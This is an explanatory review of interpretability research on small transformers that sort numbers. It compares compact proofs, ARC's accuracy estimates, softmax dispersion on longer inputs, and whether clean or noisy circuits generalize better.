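*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations with compact proofs because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. The grade measures only how useful an explanation is for proving performance. A proof guarantees that the answers are right, but it doesn't exclude a different explanation that would support an equally good proof. However, a guarantee that covers every input rules out surprises on unusual ones. The proofs also bound accuracy separately for different groups of inputs, so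 they can cover distributions other than the training distribution.

### Small errors in the worst case

Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each of the four matrices behind the QK table, then had to bound how much the product of the leftovers could change the scores within a row. Using a bound that takes little compute lowers the guaranteed accuracy by more than half, although the errors themselves are small.

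The true maximum is the 1.85 mentioned earlier. The model divides its scores by $\sqrt{32}$, so the effect on the attention scores is at most about 0.33. Moving from one number to the next changes the score by about 1.2, so the leftovers can shift attention by at most about a quarter of a step.

Finding this maximum requires multiplying out the matrices, which is the work the proof was supposed to avoid. The cheaper methods produce much higher limits:

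| How to limit the error | Limit | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the leftovers and read off the maximum | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them and use the strongest remaining pattern | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the strengths of the four strongest patterns | 43 | 6 |
| Carry the worst case through one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 400 |

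With an error limit of 14 steps, a proof can only cover lists whose largest number exceeds the second-largest by about 14 or more. By a rough calculation, that is 39 percent of all lists, not far from the 31.6 percent that the proofs needing less computation guarantee on average.

The limits grow so quickly because they allow for all the errors having the same sign. Each entry of the product is a sum over all the paths through the three inner dimensions of length 32, which gives $32^3$, or 32,768, terms. If every term has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign, the sum is $32{,}768\,\epsilon$. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the sum is typically about $\sqrt{32{,}768}\,\epsilon$, or $181\,\epsilon$. The worst case is thus 181 times the typical one, and every further multiplication would increase that ratio.

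Researchers can't assume random signs in a proof, because the weights are fixed numbers that might line up. Checking that they don't line up takes about as much work as multiplying the matrices. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise fails to build up across the parts of a network. If they are right, a model can follow a simple rule with only small, harmless errors and still have no short proof that it works.

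This suggests that verifying noisy sorting models would take a lot of computation. For the models that Urdshals and Urdshals trained without weight decay, a proof based on short rules would have to allow for the worst scatter in the tables. It should guarantee much less than the same proof for a clean model, even when both models sort every list correctly.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

Researchers can avoid assuming the worst case by estimating a model's accuracy from its weights without proving anything, assuming instead that noise with no known structure mostly cancels. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, pursues this approach. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny models, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, for testing such methods.

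ARC treats an explanation of a model as an estimate of its performance derived from its structure rather than from running examples. A good estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. This standard is demanding because, for a model with 95 percent accuracy, 10,000 random inputs are enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

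The clearest success is a recurrent network with 10 parameters that reads two numbers in sequence and identifies the smaller. The difference between its two logits has the form $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs and the coefficients depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. The network is always right in four regions and would always be right in the other two if $a_0$ and $a_1$ were equal, but there they differ by about one part in 2,048.

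The boundary between the two answers is therefore slightly tilted, which makes the model wrong on about one input in $2\pi\times2{,}048$, or 13,000. This is very close to the error rate measured by running the model. The explanation predicts how often the model fails because it covers the imperfection in the weights as well as the rule. ARC also used the explanation to write down weights of 1 and −1 that solve the task without errors.

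ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by counting the surprising facts about the weights that it has to take as given. Each yes-or-no fact that could equally well have gone the other way counts as one bit. For this network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits, comparisons of coefficients in four regions contribute 4, and the two near-equalities contribute about 22. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is no higher than the number of bits that training needed to select the weights, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. Listing what happens in every region would fail for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially.

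The largest model that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. The next model it studied in depth has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. Two of its 16 neurons together track the largest number so far. Several others approximately track the largest number excluding one particular input, minus the most recent number. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time, but it needs 22 neurons, and they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it.

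They also did not account for the errors in their approximations, which become more serious for more complex neurons, so they know part of the rule but can't use it to estimate the accuracy as well as random sampling does. ARC would regard a method that could as a major research breakthrough. The standard sorting model has more than a hundred times as many weights, although four tables can describe most of what it does.

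## Whether clean circuits perform and generalize better

Noise makes a sorting model harder to verify, but the model may still sort as well as a clean one. One view is that the scatter in its tables is harmless residue around a working rule. Another is that the scatter shows the model has matched its training lists without finding the regularity behind them, and so will fail on lists of a different kind. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue for something close to the second view for neural networks in general in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their main evidence comes from networks that draw pictures, and several results from sorting do not fit their argument.

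### Noisier tables, lower loss

Urdshals and Urdshals also tested their models on the small-gap lists, whose neighbouring numbers differ by 2.2 on average. (The appendix gives the mean gap as 0.22, apparently a slip for 2.2, since different whole numbers differ by at least 1.) The model with layer normalization but no weight decay has noisier tables than the standard model, yet it had a lower loss on these lists, about 0.01. The standard model's loss is about 0.037 even on standard lists, excluding the first number of each list. The model with neither weight decay nor layer normalization has the noisiest tables, and it did better on the small-gap lists than on the standard lists it trained on.

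The small-gap lists are unusual but not entirely new to these models. They are the standard lists that remain after many wide-gap ones are removed, so any of them could also appear in ordinary training. Ten numbers with an average gap of 2.2 span about 20. Roughly one random list in 2,400 has a span that small, so the 150,000 standard training lists should contain about 60 of them. A list with a span of 20 can't contain a gap wider than 12, because the other eight gaps take up at least 8. The test therefore leaves out the very wide gaps, where the standard model does worst. A noisy model might do even worse than the standard model there, but Urdshals and Urdshals report the loss by region only for the standard model.

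A lower loss also does not necessarily mean better sorting, because a model trained without weight decay can enlarge its logits, and so widen its margins, without changing any answers. Some of the noisier model's advantage may come from this extra confidence. Rescaling each model's logits to minimize its loss before comparing the models would remove this effect. Comparing accuracy would too, but Urdshals and Urdshals do not report accuracy on these lists. With a loss of 0.01, at most 1.4 percent of outputs can be wrong.

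Another of their models shows how high the loss can be even when a model sorts correctly. In the sorted half of its training lists, they swapped neighbouring numbers with a probability of 40 percent divided by the gap between them, so numbers that differ by 1 changed places most often. They believe the best strategy is still to sort correctly, but with less confidence. A model that matched these odds would give the right answer a probability of about 60 percent when the gap is 1, for a loss of about 0.51. The trained model had a higher loss than the standard model on correctly sorted lists, which would be expected even if all its answers were right.

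The loss figures are evidence against the idea that visible noise predicts poor performance on unfamiliar lists, at least for lists with smaller gaps, though there appears to be only one training run per noisy model. They don't show that noisy models sort better.

### A simpler model that transfers worse

The copy-suppressing model, which was trained on the small-gap lists, has a considerably lower LLC than the standard model, which would make it the simpler solution. When Urdshals and Urdshals tested each model on the other's lists, the copy-suppressing model had a considerably larger loss. During training, as one head's ranges of numbers shrank, the LLC fell and the loss on standard lists rose. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that the model found a simpler solution specialized to small gaps.

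The definition of the LLC makes this less surprising. The researchers always computed it on lists like the training lists. Suppose a weight affects only gaps wider than 12, and the training lists contain no such gaps. The training loss then doesn't depend on that weight, which lowers the LLC, but nothing in the data keeps the weight at a value that would sort wide gaps correctly, and weight decay will pull it towards zero. A low LLC can therefore partly reflect how few cases the training lists cover.

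The comparison between the two models is also lopsided. Standard lists contain many small gaps, while small-gap lists contain few wide ones, so the copy-suppressing model had to handle situations that it had rarely seen. Its poor transfer may come from its training data and have little to do with copy-suppression. The models with more heads support this reading, because they trained on standard lists and still developed a suppressing head, and their loss on small-gap lists fell as they did so. (In the four-head model, the other heads divided the numbers at the same time.)

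A better-controlled test would train both arrangements on the same data. Urdshals and Urdshals came close to this when they continued training the copy-suppressing model on standard lists and found that it kept its circuits, but they do not report how well it then sorted those lists.

### Orderly attention in larger models

The best evidence from sorting in favour of clean structure comes from Bhalla and colleagues, whose models sort by repeatedly swapping neighbouring numbers. They varied the embedding dimension from 2 to 128 in models with a single attention head and no MLP layers. A model received a reward of 1 when a swap completed the sorting and a penalty of 0.001 for every other swap, with at most 1,000 swaps per list. The reward did not depend on whether the model ranked the numbers in an orderly way internally.

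Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless propose that successful models sort with two mechanisms. The last row of attention weights gives larger numbers larger values, and the model then swaps the two neighbours with the largest drop in value from left to right. Suppose the numbers 1 to 4 have the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, the row is 0.6, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3. The value drops by 0.5 from 3 to 1 and by 0.6 from 4 to 2, so the model swaps 4 and 2. Swapping 3 and 1 would have been just as correct, so the model's choice can help show whether it follows the proposed rule or merely makes correct swaps.

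The table shows how often accurate models chose the swap that the rule predicts. For comparison, it includes calculated figures for an imaginary model that ranks the numbers perfectly but picks at random among the correct swaps. These calculated figures are averages over all unsorted orderings.

| | Chose the largest difference | Chose one of the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| Six numbers, accurate models | 76.2% | 94.0% |
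| Six numbers, random correct swap | 45% | 82% |
| Eight numbers, accurate models | 76.8% | 92.5% |
| Eight numbers, random correct swap | 31% | 61% |

Accurate models therefore follow the swap rule more often than expected by chance. The results for eight numbers are stronger evidence of this than the 94 percent for six numbers, because a random correct swap would follow the rule 82 percent of the time with six.

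With the longest training, average accuracy on six numbers levelled off near 100 percent at a dimension of about 6. The attention ranking and the match with the swap rule kept improving up to a dimension of about 30.

Even the larger models did not rank every pair correctly. Of the 720 orderings of six numbers, 57, such as 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 6, have only one correct swap, and a fully accurate model always makes it. If the attention row always ranked 2 above 3, the rule would miss the swap in this example. So the ranking errors must depend on the rest of the list, or another part of the model must correct them.

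On lists of eight numbers, the more accurate models did tend to be more orderly. Only 37.4 percent of the models with a dimension above 16 became fully accurate. Attention ranked 78 percent of pairs correctly in models with full or nearly full accuracy and 57 percent in the others, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The less accurate models also chose one of the two largest differences only 54.1 percent of the time. This fits the view that disorder is a sign of a poor solution, although unfinished training could explain both the disorder and the errors. Average accuracy was 74.3 percent after two million training steps and 90.7 percent after ten million.

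Bhalla and colleagues attribute some failures of small models to a "local greedy trap", in which a model swaps the most obviously wrong pair and neglects the order of the whole list. But swapping any two neighbours that are out of order brings a list one step closer to being sorted, so a greedy model would succeed if it could tell which pairs were wrong. The more basic problem is probably that small models can't always identify those pairs.

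Larger models' representations were more consistent across training runs, which is part of what the researchers mean by "robust". They suggest that these models may also transfer better to longer lists and tolerate more noise, but did not test either. They measured accuracy on all 720 orderings of six numbers and all 40,320 of eight, so no new inputs of those lengths remained.

### Attention on longer lists

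Longer lists are a problem even for a well-organized head. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The training sets had at most 16 items. At that size the head put nearly all its attention on the largest item, but the attention spread out as the sets grew, until it was almost even. Accuracy, averaged over ten training runs, fell with it:

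| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| With sharpened attention | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

The softmax makes this spreading, called dispersion, unavoidable. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores a head can give. The best case for the correct item is that it has the highest score and the other $n-1$ items all have the lowest. Its share of attention is then

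$$a = \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+n-1},$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows. Veličković and colleagues prove that $\delta$ has a fixed limit in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, softmax attention over the whole input and continuous layers. Each layer turns a bounded set of vectors into another bounded set, however many items there are. With enough items, every attention share in every such head must therefore become arbitrarily small.

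How soon this matters depends on the spread, $\delta$. When the researchers fed a file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the spread averaged 5.7 across its heads. By the formula, a head with that spread can give a single token at most about 7 percent of its attention. The head with the widest spread, 14.8, could give one token more than 99 percent.

The standard sorting model never gets near the limit of infinitely many items. Without repeats, a list of numbers from 0 to 50 has at most 51 elements, and the last scored step then involves 102 tokens, compared with 20 for a ten-number list. With a spread of 5, the correct number's greatest possible share would fall from 89 to 60 percent. A copying head would still give the right answer, because the other 40 percent is spread over many different numbers. (The trained model would also need embeddings for positions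 that it never saw in training.)

Repeated numbers make dispersion more likely to cause errors because the attention on copies of a wrong number adds up. In the models that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it. Under pure copying, a single 30 therefore outweighs three 29s, the most that can appear with it in a list of four. In a list of five, four 29s would outweigh the 30, causing an error even if the tables followed their rule exactly.

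Weight decay, which tidied the tables of the sorting models, may even make longer lists harder. Veličković and colleagues show that

$$\delta \le 2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\|y\|\,\max_i\|x_i\|,$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest singular values of the query and key matrices, $y$ is the vector that the query comes from and the $x_i$ are the vectors that the keys come from. Layer normalization fixes the size of the vectors, so a wide spread then requires large weights. Weight decay works against these. On the other hand, the researchers warn that large weights encourage overfitting and make it more likely that the wrong item gets the highest score.

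The second kind of error, a wrong ranking, explains why sharper attention helped so little in their experiment. They sharpened it by dividing the scores by a number below 1, chosen according to how spread out the attention was. This increases the lead of whichever item ranks first, even if it is the wrong one. The largest values are also closer together in longer sets, because the range of values stays the same while the number of items grows. For $n$ values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the expected difference between the two largest is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. As $n$ grows, any fixed amount of noise in the scores will eventually exceed that difference.

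In this case, noise that was harmless at the training length causes errors on larger inputs, as the second view predicts. Sorting whole numbers without repeats limits this effect, because two numbers always differ by at least 1, and a fifth of the gaps in the standard training lists are already 1.

### A clean algorithm for any length

*In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* (Daneshmand, 2026) proves that a transformer with one fixed set of weights can approximately sort lists of any length using the same procedure. The method treats sorting as a matching problem. Given numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and increasing places $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it looks for the pairing with the smallest total of squared differences $(x_i-y_j)^2$. With the numbers 0.5 and 0.1 and the places 0 and 1, keeping the given order gives a total of $0.25+0.81=1.06$, while putting 0.1 first gives $0.01+0.25=0.26$. The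 pairing with the smallest total always puts the numbers in increasing order.

An attention pattern can represent such a pairing if each row puts all its weight on one place. Daneshmand works with a softened version that spreads the weight a little, to a degree set by a number $\lambda$, and whose solution has the form

$$P_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-(x_i-y_j)^2+u_i+v_j}{\lambda}-1\right).$$

The adjustments $u_i$ and $v_j$ ensure that every number and every place gets its proper total. Extra columns in the input store these adjustments, and two attention heads in each layer carry out one step of gradient descent on them. After $\ell$ layers, the error is at most of the order of $\sqrt{n}\,e^{1/\lambda}/\sqrt{\ell}$.

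This doesn't contradict the result on dispersion, because Daneshmand's inputs can be any real numbers rather than items from a finite vocabulary, and his guarantee gets weaker for longer lists unless the network also gets deeper. The softening also blurs long lists. If $n$ numbers and their places are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the formula gives a neighbouring place about $e^{-1/(\lambda n^2)}$ times as much weight as the correct one. *Provable optimal transport with transformers* (Daneshmand, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used $\lambda=0.005$ in its experiments. At that value, the neighbour's relative weight is about 4 percent for eight numbers but 61 percent for twenty. Keeping it constant would require $\lambda$ to shrink as $1/n^2$, and the factor $e^{1/\lambda}$ in the error limit would then grow exponentially in $n^2$.

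For $\lambda=0.005$, that factor is already $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$, so the guarantee is of no practical use at any depth anyone could build. The network does far better than guaranteed. With hand-set weights and 2,000 layers, it turned 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0 into 0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73. With the same weights, it sorted a list of eight numbers to within 0.035.

Daneshmand also trained a 20-layer version on lists of seven numbers and found that its attention approximated the correct pairing for lists of eight and nine too. The attention patterns matter because correct output is weak evidence that the network sorts. Each training list was a shuffled version of $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$, and the places had the same values in order. The input therefore already contained the sorted list, which a network could in principle copy without using the shuffled numbers. When he removed the extra columns,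 the learned attention pattern was much further from the correct pairing.

The hand-built network's mechanism is completely clean because its designer knows what every weight does. This lets the same weights work at every input length, though how precisely the network sorts still depends on its depth and how sharp its attention is.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Clean and noisy sorting models usually differ in their outputs as well as their circuits, if only in confidence. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues compared two networks with practically identical outputs on every input. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on all the pixels draws a picture, in this case a skull. Each neuron's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds up the final image.

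The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. An evolutionary algorithm changed the networks behind the chosen images, and nobody set a skull as the target. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same number of layers and neurons but random starting weights, and trained it by ordinary gradient descent to match the first network's colour at every pixel.

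The networks look very different inside. The evolved network is left-right symmetric from the early layers onward, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Only 24 of its neuron pictures are distinct. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns, with hardly any symmetry before the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call this organization fractured, because a single regularity is split into unconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other.

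Changing the weights reveals the difference. Varying one weight of the evolved network changes the height of the mouth, and varying another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight the researchers varied distorted the picture without producing a meaningful change. They selected the examples in their figures but published the complete set. To check whether their finding depended on how they examined the trained network, they also combined its neurons differently and moved all the weights in random directions, with similar results. They found the same difference with two other Picbreeder images and with networks that use a more common type of neuron.

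Kumar and colleagues argue that fractured networks will generalize worse where data are scarce, be less creative and learn new things less easily. The skull image cannot test the claim about generalization, because none of its pixels are new to either network. It does show that the evolved network is easier to modify in useful ways, but the comparison favours that network. People on Picbreeder chose which variations survived, which rewarded networks whose changes made visual sense, whereas the other network was trained only to match colours. The target picture was also the evolved network's own output, so a compact solution was sure to exist in that network's form.

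For large models, Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, also in all three trials. This suggests that its addition depended on what it was counting. The example is only one pair of questions put to a model from 2020, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such signs become harder to find in later models. They think the fracture may persist even when the answers are correct, as it does in their skull example.

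By their definition, the standard sorting model is fractured too. Its heads all copy the next larger number, each within its own range of numbers, although one head could cover every range. Urdshals and Urdshals consider this division a simplification because the LLC falls when it develops. So a circuit can become simpler by one standard and more fractured by another. Neither standard has yet predicted which sorting models will do well on unfamiliar lists.

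Kumar and colleagues' claim about learning would be easier to check in sorting models than in large models. One could take models with clean and noisy tables that sort equally well, train them further on lists with repeated numbers, and count the training steps each needs to sort those lists too. If the noise is only residue, both kinds of model should need about the same number of steps.
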